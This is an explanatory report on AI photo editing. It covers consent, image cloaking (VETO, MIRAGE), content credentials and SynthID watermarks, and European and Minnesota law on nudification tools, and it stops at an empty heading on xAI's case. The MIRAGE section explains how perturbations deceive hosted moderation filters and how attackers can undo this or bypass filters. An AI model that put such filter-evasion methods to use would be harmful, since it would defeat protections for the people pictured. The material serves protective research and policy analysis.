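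### When consent is hard to give

#### Children

A young child can't judge what an edited picture might mean for them in ten years, so a parent normally decides. An AI editor would have to verify that the user is the child's parent, and a selfie can't prove that. Parents can also disagree, particularly after a separation, and a teenager may object to a picture that both parents like.

OpenAI applied tighter limits to Sora videos when its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload or a cameo, rather than trying to verify parents. That seems the better approach for photographs too, because an edit that sexualises a child is wrong whoever approves it, and removing a scratch from a school portrait hardly needs a consent procedure.

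#### The dead

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI stopped users from depicting King after his daughter Bernice complained. OpenAI also let the estates of historical figures request removal or blocking, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*. In effect, a famous person's relatives could opt out on that person's behalf.

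When the person in a photograph has died, the way an edit makes them appear to act is a better guide to whether it is acceptable than the number of relatives who have agreed. Most dead people have no estate that watches for AI videos of them, and several grandchildren may have equal claims to the same portrait. It would be absurd to require every grandchild's approval to repair a crease in a photograph of their grandmother. Showing her endorsing a political party is different, because she can't correct the impression it gives.

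#### Group photographs

If an editor needs everyone's consent, one unreachable cousin can block the edit. Suppose that the user can reach each person and get a yes with probability q, and that their answers are independent. The chance that all n people agree is

qⁿ

If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees is 59% for five people, 35% for ten and 4% for a class photograph of thirty. These figures are only illustrative, because relatives' answers aren't independent, but they show how quickly a rule that works for portraits becomes impractical for groups.

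An editor could ask for consent only from the people whose appearance the edit changes. A user could then brighten the background or smooth one person's shirt without consulting the rest, but would still need a passer-by's consent to remove them from the photograph.

#### Public figures and satire

Sora users made videos of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stealing graphics processors and other people's content, as PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025) reported. They could do so because Altman had let everyone use his likeness, but a politician who prefers not to be mocked wouldn't give that permission. Consent is therefore the wrong test for political satire. A company that wants to allow satire has to judge whether viewers will take the picture as a joke, or whether it is sexual.

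#### Consent that changes or was never free

Agreeing to a professional headshot doesn't mean agreeing to a swimsuit picture. Sora came closest to recording this difference by letting users write instructions, but they had to foresee what they would dislike. They could also withdraw permission later, but that can't bring back a video someone has already downloaded and sent to others.

Pressure is harder to detect, and Umbach and colleagues found that the abuser is often a partner. A controlling partner can stand beside someone while they complete a live check, and the software will record a match. The partner may also demand access to the account, which would make the notifications useless. Because the company can't tell who agreed willingly and who agreed out of fear, a filter against nudification should probably apply even when the editor has a record of consent. Adults who want such a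 picture of themselves would lose out, and some would regard that as paternalistic.

### Putting the refusal into the photograph

All these procedures depend on a company being willing to ask for consent, so they don't apply when someone runs an open-weight editor at home. Image cloaking instead lets the owner of a photograph make barely visible changes to it before sharing it, so that AI editors fail on it.

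#### VETO

VETO, a method developed by Grebe and colleagues, alters a photograph to disrupt the attention mechanism that an editing model uses to carry a face into the new picture. The alteration spreads each token's attention across the whole source photograph instead of concentrating it on the matching part. A token for a woman's cheek then receives a mixture of cheek, hair and wallpaper, from which the model can't rebuild her face.

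The researchers measure the spread with entropy:

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

where each a is the attention that a token gives to one token in the other picture. Take a source with only four tokens. If the new token gives 97% of its attention to one and 1% to each of the others, H is 0.17. If it gives 25% to each, H is 1.39, the highest value possible in this example. VETO looks for changes to the photograph that raise the total, counting attention both from the new picture to the source and from the source to the new picture.

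To find those changes, the software runs the editor on the photograph with an empty instruction, so the owner doesn't have to guess what an abuser will type. In place of a half-finished edit, it uses the photograph's encoding mixed with random noise. It then calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect H, adjusts the pixels to raise H, and repeats this 100 times. The calculation requires the editor's weights because it traces each pixel's effect through the network.

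Human raters judged how often edits still succeeded on photographs protected by VETO and by three earlier cloaks:

| Editor and type of edit | No cloak | PhotoGuard | EditShield | DeContext | VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, within the scene | 89.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| FLUX.2, new scene | 88.7% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 50.7% | 7.3% |
| FIBO-Edit, within the scene | 86.0% | 59.3% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
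| FIBO-Edit, new scene | 58.7% | 41.3% | 29.3% | 34.7% | 16.7% |

On FLUX.2, VETO stopped nearly every edit within the original scene. For new scenes, it was no better than PhotoGuard and slightly worse than EditShield, but it damaged the photograph much less. On a scale of perceived difference where 0 means identical, VETO's changes to these pictures scored 0.05, compared with 0.16 for EditShield and 0.22 for PhotoGuard.

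The second editor, FIBO-Edit, was harder to defeat. About one in six new-scene edits still succeeded, even though VETO could change each colour value by up to 12 steps out of 255, compared with 4 for FLUX.2.

A cloak made for FLUX.2 also worked on several modified versions of it and on a smaller model from the same family. An automated judge rated at most 6% of edits as successful on any of these models. The researchers could also protect a picture against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit by using the two models' weights. Neither result shows that a cloak would work on an unrelated future editor.

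Ordinary image processing is a more immediate problem because cropping or JPEG compression can substantially weaken VETO. The researchers made a more resistant version by optimising it over randomly altered copies of the photograph. With this version, edits to an untouched file succeeded at 3% of their usual rate, but the figure rose to 55% after compression and resizing that imitated a social network's processing of uploads. Posting a cloaked portrait online may therefore remove much of its protection before any abuser sees it.

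This weakness is not new. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlurGuard* that it favours the attacker because the owner has to commit to a cloak before publishing, while the attacker can later choose from every removal method available. They found that earlier cloaks added fine-grained noise that stands out from the patterns of a natural photograph, so software can find and remove it. Their method blurs the noise by different amounts in different parts of the picture, and it held up better than earlier cloaks against a range of removal tools. In Grebe and colleagues' tests of VETO, a purification tool called GridPure remained a serious problem.

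#### MIRAGE

*MIRAGE* protects photographs from hosted editors, whose weights outsiders can't obtain. It targets the moderation filter rather than the image generator, making an innocent photograph look forbidden so that the service refuses to edit it. These refusals are deliberate false alarms, of the kind that annoy honest users.

The researchers read the policies of OpenAI, Google and xAI to find out what all three prohibit, and collected pictures and captions of such content. They couldn't use the companies' own filters, so they used a group of freely available networks that turn a picture into a vector, plus some open moderation models. The software changes the photograph so that its vectors move closer to those of the forbidden examples. For one example, y, it tries to maximise

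cos(F₁(x + δ), F₁(y)) + … + cos(Fₙ(x + δ), Fₙ(y))

where x is the photograph, δ is the change, and each F is one of the networks. A change that deceives many different networks has a good chance of deceiving an unknown filter as well. Sexually explicit examples worked best, because the companies moderate them most strictly.

When the researchers reran the tests on 10 June 2026, the services refused more than 88% of the protected pictures. OpenAI's editor refused almost all of them, and Google's and xAI's refused close to 90%. Earlier cloaks, including PhotoGuard and BlurGuard, barely worked on these services. The test set had only 148 pictures, and the changes could be as large as 16 steps out of 255, enough to leave visible marks on some photographs.

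MIRAGE survives everyday processing better than VETO does. Halving the size of a picture or compressing it heavily made no difference, and OpenAI's editor still refused 72% of the time in the worst case, a square crop with added contrast and sharpening. But when the researchers simulated an attack that used similar public networks to push the picture away from the forbidden examples, refusals by Google's and xAI's editors fell to 12.5%, though the attack also degraded the face. An attacker can also avoid the filter altogether by editing with an open-weight model.

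The two methods therefore cover different editors. An open-weight editor run at home usually has no filter for MIRAGE to trigger, and Grebe and colleagues didn't test VETO on the hosted services. Someone who wanted both protections would have to apply both methods to the same photograph, and neither paper tests whether the changes would interfere with each other.

MIRAGE also works only while the companies' filters are easy to fool. Companies can change their moderation without notice, and a company that made its filter more accurate to stop blocking family pictures might disable the cloak by accident. If a parent cloaks a child's portrait by making it resemble sexual content, a filter could also misclassify it as child abuse material and flag whoever uploads it, including a grandparent who only wants it restored. The paper reports no such case.

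#### Who can use a cloak

Computing a VETO cloak for FLUX.2 requires running the editor itself, which needs hardware that few people own. A website could compute the cloak for them, but they would have to trust it with the unprotected photograph.

Neither method has a published test against nudification. Grebe and colleagues' harmful tasks cover defamation and graphic violence, while the test of MIRAGE on pictures of people used a harmless instruction to put the person in an office. The MIRAGE result should partly carry over to nudification, because MIRAGE's refusals don't depend on the instruction. VETO's result may not, since an abuser might accept a nudified picture that looks less like the person than the raters required.

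Cloaking also gives control to whoever holds the file, who isn't always the person pictured. A school can publish an uncloaked class photograph, and a former partner can keep the originals. Adding a cloak later doesn't protect copies that other people have already saved, and an abuser needs only one uncloaked copy to make an edit.

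## Content credentials and watermarks

Marking identifies an edited picture as AI-made but doesn't prevent the edit, as consent checks and cloaks are meant to. Companies mark pictures with content credentials, a signed record stored in the picture's file, and with watermarks, signals hidden in the pixels that software can detect. European law has required new AI image tools to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and older ones since 2 December.

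### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard for content credentials. Provenance means where a file came from and what has happened to it since.

Suppose a daughter gives ChatGPT the 1985 portrait of her parents and asks for a picture of them on their honeymoon beach. The editing tool creates the record in three steps:

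1. It writes statements about the new picture, which C2PA calls assertions. These can include the fact that an AI model made the picture.
2. It runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The tool adds this hash to the assertions, which ties the record to this picture and no other.
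3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.

The assertions, claim and signature together form what C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls a manifest.

When someone opens the file in a program that supports the standard, the program checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the signer's certificate is still valid. It then checks the assertions and the records of any earlier pictures used to make this one. Finally, it recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the signed hash. If everything matches, the picture hasn't changed since the tool signed it.

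The certificates are the same type that websites use to prove their identity to a browser. C2PA (2025) chose established standards like this one so that existing software could adopt the system easily.

The viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A valid signature from OpenAI is good evidence that OpenAI's tool made the picture. A valid signature from a camera shows that the camera recorded the scene, but the scene may have been staged, and whoever posts the photograph can still give it a false caption.

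### What happens when the picture moves on

If the daughter opens the beach picture in another program that supports the standard and adds a sunset, the program can write a new manifest when she exports the file. The new manifest contains a new hash and can include the old manifest as part of the picture's history. C2PA recommends creating manifests only at significant moments, such as an export, because each one needs a signature and a long chain is harder to check.

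A program that doesn't support the standard may discard the record when it saves the picture. If it keeps the old record with the new pixels, the hash no longer matches. A viewer can then tell that someone changed the picture after the tool signed it, but not what they changed.

A screenshot of a picture doesn't keep its content credentials, because it is a new file containing only what was on the screen. Resizing the picture, converting it to another format or uploading it can also remove them, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

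In a Washington Post test, reporters used the default settings to post a video made in Sora to eight social platforms. The video's credentials named OpenAI as the issuer. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any indication of where the video came from, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

A platform can also read the record, add its own label and then discard the record. Most large platforms do this, according to the marketing site Make Influence. People on the platform would still see the label, but anyone who downloaded the picture and posted it elsewhere would pass on the file without the record.

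### How software detects a watermark

A watermark changes the pixels themselves, so it can survive a screenshot. The detector's developer has to choose how strong a signal must be to count as a watermark.

In a simple textbook scheme, a company hides the same 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in every picture its tool makes. A detector reads 32 bits from a picture and counts how many match the company's pattern. In an unmarked photograph, each bit matches by chance half the time, so about 16 will match.

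Suppose the company treats a picture as marked if at least 28 bits match. Of the 2³² possible patterns, one has no mismatches, 32 have one, 496 have two, 4,960 have three and 35,960 have four. The chance that an unmarked picture passes is therefore

(1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960) / 2³² = 41,449 / 4,294,967,296

or about 1 in 100,000.

The company could avoid nearly all false alarms by requiring all 32 bits to match, but compression and cropping damage some of the bits in watermarked pictures. The table shows the trade-off if each bit of a watermark has a 90% chance of surviving.

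| Matching bits required | Chance that an unmarked picture passes | Chance that a damaged watermark is found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 3% |
| 30 | 1 in 8.1 million | 37% |
| 28 | 1 in 104,000 | 79% |
| 26 | 1 in 3,700 | 96% |
| 24 | 1 in 286 | 99.7% |

These figures assume that every bit behaves like a separate coin toss. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that the bits a real detector reads from an unmarked photograph usually don't, so the true rate of false alarms can be quite different.

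### SynthID

SynthID, Google's watermark, uses two neural networks instead of the textbook scheme. The encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and the decoder scores how likely any picture is to be marked. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator.

Google trained the networks to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

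where x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random change such as compression or rotation. The function ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark and the second for finding one in an unmarked picture. The training also limits how different f(x) may look from x, which keeps the watermark invisible. A looser limit would make the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see.

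To choose a threshold, Gowal and colleagues compare a picture's score with those of n reference pictures that are known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of reference pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 reference pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A company that accepts false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures would treat this picture as marked. The software can make the same comparison with marked reference pictures and give no answer when the result is unclear. This method doesn't depend on coin tosses, but the reference pictures have to resemble the pictures people will check.

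By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark. Gowal and colleagues published tests of SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration. They set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be wrongly identified as marked. The strongest competitor in the tests was WAM, a watermark from Meta.

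| Alterations | Watermarks found, SynthID-O | Watermarks found, WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several at once, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Human raters also noticed fewer flaws in pictures watermarked with SynthID-O than in those that used other methods. That matters for family photographs, which people may print and frame.

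Google ran these tests on its own product, and they cover everyday changes to a picture. Someone determined to hide a picture's origin can sometimes remove or damage either kind of mark.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also high for a platform that checks every upload. Out of a million unmarked photographs, the platform would wrongly label about 1,000 as AI-made. Such a label on a genuine photograph of police violence could help the police deny what happened. With a stricter threshold, the platform would make fewer of these errors but miss more real watermarks.

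### Which companies add marks

OpenAI began adding content credentials to pictures from DALL·E 3 in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced that it would also add SynthID watermarks to pictures made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service. The two complement each other because the credentials can record details such as when a picture was made and with which tool, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

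OpenAI also opened a public checker for uploaded pictures. If it finds neither credentials nor a watermark, it doesn't report that the picture came from somewhere else, because the picture may have lost them. It can also find one without the other. In an example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the check finds credentials that give OpenAI's name, the model and the time of creation, but no watermark.

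The checker covers only OpenAI's own products, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, found detectors for only six of 13 companies. A person who finds a suspicious picture of themselves may therefore have to try several checkers, and some companies may not offer one.

Sharing a watermark could reduce that problem. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs among Google's partners for SynthID.

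Camera makers can also use content credentials to show that a photograph came from a camera. Sony and Nikon are members of C2PA. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers, describes Google's Pixel 10 as the first phone to sign every photo. If someone edits a signed photograph to put a man in handcuffs, the man could produce the original with its earlier time-stamp. He would need the original file, though. Most existing photographs were never signed, and a scan of a 1985 print can't prove what the camera recorded in 1985.

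### Whether social platforms show the labels

Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks in 2025 to test whether platforms label AI-made content, and found that five major ones repeatedly failed to. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
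| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first test. But this was an easy test, because the pictures came from large companies that had promised to support labelling. The platforms would probably do worse on pictures from tools that add no marks.

Some failures started with the company that made the picture. Indicator found that Meta's AI tool didn't seem to add content credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The tool instead used metadata defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body. According to IPTC, Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these pictures as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

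Both audits took place before OpenAI adopted SynthID and before the European marking duty began, so the rates may have risen since. OpenAI's second mark will help only on platforms that check for it.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI tools, to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make a way of detecting the mark available. Deployers, the people or organisations that use the tools professionally, must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake, and a hidden mark isn't enough for that. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

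A hidden mark informs only viewers who check for it. The law requires that people get the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check a picture and opens the detector.

#### Which edits need a mark

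The Commission published these guidelines on 20 July 2026. They aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter a picture.

| Edit | Does the provider have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Remove red-eye, brighten slightly or colourise a black-and-white photograph | No |
| Blur a witness's face | No |
| Repair a crease across the father's face | Unclear |
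| Remove a stranger from the edge of the picture | Only if it changes the picture's meaning |
| Replace a face, or change someone's body shape or skin colour | Yes |
| Put the parents on their honeymoon beach | Yes |

It is unclear whether repairing a crease across the father's face requires a mark, because the Commission exempts the removal of dust spots but requires a mark for "substantial facial modification". The repair is meant to restore his appearance, but the model has to invent part of his face. A provider can avoid the question by marking everything, but then a detector couldn't distinguish the watermark on the repaired portrait from the watermark on a picture of the father in handcuffs. Content credentials can record what the edit did, if the tool includes that information and the record survives.

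#### Who is left out

The labelling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, even if they post the result on social media. The company whose tool made the picture still has to mark it. The exemption covers a teenager who posts a fake of a classmate, at least under Article 50. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest, but the final version exempts deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity.

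Platforms that only distribute other people's pictures aren't deployers either. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms have separate duties to reduce risks from deceptive content, and labelling is one way they can do so.

The law also covers AI systems released under open-source licences. It doesn't cover models released on their own as components for others to build on, though the Commission encourages developers to add marking to those too. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it for personal use may therefore produce unmarked pictures without anyone breaking Article 50.

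The disclosure rules are less strict for obvious satire. A professional user must still disclose that AI made a satirical picture of a politician, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke.

#### The code of practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, explains how companies can meet these duties. Providers who sign agree to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets the law's requirement to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that meets the metadata requirements.

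About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight FLUX models. xAI was not on the list in September. It still has to obey the law, but must show regulators that its own method is good enough, while signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply.

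As of 5 December, only three days have passed since the duty began to apply to systems that were already on the market, so it is too early to measure its effect.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Telling people that AI made a deceptive picture isn't enough, because a voter may accept that AI made a picture of a politician taking a bribe and still believe that the politician is corrupt. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes a survey of 1,300 people which found that labels can help people identify AI-made content, but that wrong or missing labels could weaken trust in the whole system. The results CJID describes don't show whether people stopped believing or sharing what they saw.

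In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines, rather than pictures, to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and labelled some of the headlines as AI-generated. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

The label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. If the same is true of pictures, a label could make people doubt a photograph that AI had only sharpened. The result supports the exemption for minor edits and suggests that a label should describe what AI changed as well as disclose its use.

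People who get used to seeing labels on AI-made pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. Instagram labelled only 14% of the test pictures, so that assumption would often be wrong.

### What marks can and can't remedy

#### Deception

Marks are most useful against deception when someone has a reason to check for them. A newspaper editor who receives a dramatic photograph can upload it to a detector, and a positive result from a reliable detector is strong evidence that AI was involved.

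A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose that a share p of the doubtful pictures a newspaper receives are AI-made and that detectors find marks on a share c of those. If genuine photographs never cause false alarms, the chance that a picture with no detected mark is AI-made is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If half the pictures are AI-made, a picture with no detected mark has a 5% chance of being AI-made when detectors find marks on 95% of AI-made pictures. That chance rises to 29% when they find marks on 60% of AI-made pictures, and to 44% when they find marks on only 20%.

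The share c depends on which tools people use and how well a watermark survives. SynthID-O's 99.98% detection rate applies to pictures that contain its watermark. If most deceptive pictures come from tools that add no watermark, a perfect watermark on other pictures would hardly help the editor.

#### Tracing a picture to a tool

A mark could help victims of sexual or deceptive fakes identify the tool used, so they would know where to complain. Researchers could also check collections of fakes for marks to estimate how many came from mainstream editors, though they would miss any images that had lost their marks.

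A mark identifies the tool but not the user. The Commission says companies shouldn't process information about a picture's creator for marking and detection. This protects the privacy of people who only want to restore a family photograph. To find an abuser, the police would need other evidence, such as the company's account records.

#### Sexual fakes and unpermitted use

A label doesn't undo a sexual violation, though it may keep people from believing that the person shown really posed for the picture. The Commission likewise advises that a label should not affect whether a picture is illegal.

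Labeling a deepfake of a real person does not give a business permission to use that person's face, and under the guidelines the business must also comply with data protection law and with laws that protect people's images and voices.

Marks are also least common in the tools that make sexual abuse easiest. The operators of a nudification app have little reason to help victims trace its pictures, and someone running an open-weight model at home may be using software that adds no watermark. Filters that block nudification are least common in the same tools, but a working filter prevents the picture from being made, while a watermark can help only afterward, and only if someone checks for it.

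## What the law demands of companies that offer photo editing

European law now requires companies to filter the images their AI tools produce as well as mark them as AI-generated. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including general editors with inadequate safeguards. Minnesota passed a stricter ban, but xAI challenged it as a violation of free speech, and an appeals court has put it on hold. Both laws apply to the company behind the tool, while other laws apply to the user who makes an image or the website that hosts it.

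### The European ban, clause by clause

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, adds two practices to the AI Act's list of prohibitions. The first concerns child sexual abuse material, and the second, realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent.

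A company that breaks either prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for failing to mark AI-made pictures. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

Much of the detail is in the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the text.

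#### Intimate parts

The recitals list the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people that show neither these parts nor sexually explicit activity.

The ban therefore does not cover a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, so a company that allowed the Grok edit of Maddie today would not break it. The clause on children might not cover a picture of a child in swimwear either, because it relies on a 2011 directive that covers sexually explicit conduct and pictures of a child's sexual organs made mainly for sexual purposes.

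A picture counts as realistic if it credibly depicts the person's face, voice or body, even in an absurd setting. A convincing nude of a colleague standing on the moon would count, but a cartoon of her would not. The ban has no exception for pictures labelled as AI-made.

#### An identifiable person

The regulation doesn't define "identifiable", but the AI Act takes its definition of personal data from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly. Courts will probably read the new ban the same way. If they do, a picture with the face cropped out could still show an identifiable person if a tattoo or caption reveals who they are.

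Nude images of people who don't exist remain legal if the people look like adults. But filters can't reliably distinguish these images from nudes of real people, so a cautious provider will have to block both.

#### Consent

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and the person pictured must give it "for that generation or manipulation". Someone who agrees to a topless picture for a medical consultation has not agreed to a pornographic one. A setting that lets everyone use a person's likeness, like the one Notopoulos chose in Sora, would almost certainly be too general. A box ticked by the user wouldn't be enough either, because consent has to come from the person pictured.

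The recitals allow medical and virtual try-on tools to show intimate parts with this kind of consent. Doctors may also make such images of patients who can't consent, for example in an emergency.

#### Edits to pictures that are already intimate

A tool may edit an existing nude photograph if the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the nature of any sexual activity shown. The recitals give changing the background, adding a heading and increasing the brightness or contrast as examples. This ban therefore doesn't require a provider to refuse when a woman asks it to brighten a nude photograph of herself.

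#### When a general editor breaks the law

The ban applies to a provider in two situations. In the first, the tool's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. In the second, the tool has another purpose, but three things are true:

- The forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

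The recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

These two descriptions of the standard don't fully agree. A filter that misses one harmful picture in 25 greatly reduces their number, but a judge might not call that reliable prevention. Neither the articles nor the recitals specify a required recall or a permitted number of failures. The state of the art also improves, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. The European Commission's original guidelines on prohibited AI practices don't clarify the standard, because they date from February 2025, before the ban existed.

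Companies may still develop models that can produce such images. They may also test their safeguards against child abuse material where national law provides a defence for doing so. This testing should make it easier to measure the filters' error rates, which companies seldom publish.

### Three systems under the European test

A nudification app is the easiest case, because its purpose is to produce intimate images of real people. Its provider can stay within the law only by making sure those people consent. Under the recitals, such a service should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A live check that the person consenting is the one in the uploaded photograph might be enough, unless that person was under pressure.

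A hosted assistant with filters, such as ChatGPT, is legal if its safeguards are adequate. Since the test applies to the system and its safeguards, one nude image that gets past the filter doesn't automatically mean the provider has broken the law. But the provider is in a much weaker position if a researcher reports a phrase that reliably gets past the filter and it does nothing. Grok's website in January 2026 would probably have failed the test because users could easily get pictures showing nudity. The test would not have covered many of the bikini pictures on X.

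The law is hardest to apply to open-weight editors. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to prohibited practices, so publishing the code freely is no defence. However, like the marking duty, the ban may not cover a model's weights released on their own. Someone who adds an interface and puts the editor on a website is clearly offering a system. If the website undresses people in photographs in response to a plain request, as seven popular tools on Hugging Face did, its operator has little defence.

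A developer might instead publish a complete editor with a working filter, which a user then switches off by deleting one line of code. Nobody has yet decided whether deleting a line is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, the developer was required to foresee it. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and the recitals accept that corrective measures should take open-source distribution into account.

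The ban on use and the labelling duty don't apply to people who use AI for personal reasons. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo falls under national criminal law instead. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish certain sexual deepfakes without consent.

The Commission's AI Office will supervise many of the largest services, including AI built into very large platforms such as X. For those platforms, supervision starts with the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already requires. This relies on companies to assess their own AI, and Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of three such assessments.

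### AlgorithmWatch's support and its worries

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, supported a ban while EU lawmakers were still negotiating it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in the organisation's April policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, that existing rules left a gap because the Digital Services Act deals mainly with how images spread and national criminal laws vary widely. A ban in the AI Act, they said, would reach the companies whose tools make the images. They also argued that these fakes silence women and so limit their part in democratic life.

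Their main worry was liability for other people's misuse. No provider can guarantee that users will never get around its safeguards, so they wanted the ban to cover only providers that lacked adequate ones. They wanted liability to fall on any third party that built an application on someone else's model and removed the model's protections. They warned that the ban could otherwise harm open-source developers who had taken reasonable precautions.

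The final text's test of reasonable and adequate safeguards largely resolves the first worry, but the text only partly resolves the second. The phrase "significant technical modification" protects developers if someone retrains their model to make nudes, but it is unclear whether it also covers the case of the deleted line. A volunteer who can't pay lawyers to argue the point, as a large company can, may decide not to publish the editor.

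Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted to require consent before an editing tool could be used to make any content that shows a real person, except for art and satire. Lawmakers left this requirement out of the ban. Like OpenAI's 2025 consent rule, the requirement would have blocked many harmless edits.

### Minnesota's stricter ban

Minnesota's law, House File 1606, grew out of a case that predates the Grok episode. Three women told a legislative committee in February 2026 that the same man, whom they knew and trusted, had made fake sexual images of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to notify the others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum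 of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses this testimony to argue for regulating the tools. Lawsuits reach few perpetrators because many victims never learn who made the images.

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August makes a company liable if it lets someone use its service to "nudify" a picture. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that the original didn't show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person pictured. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, according to Kosseff (2026) in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, and victims can sue for damages. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only one House member voted against it.

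Unlike the European ban, the law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable for a picture even if it had good safeguards and didn't know what the user was doing. The law also defines intimate parts more broadly, using a definition from the state's law on sexual offences that includes the groin, the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast.

That definition could affect ordinary edits. Suppose the family with the 1985 portrait asks to see the parents on their honeymoon beach, and the editor puts them in swimwear. The new picture shows their inner thighs, which the formal portrait didn't. The Minnesota law, read literally, could cover this edit, while the European ban would not.

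#### xAI's case

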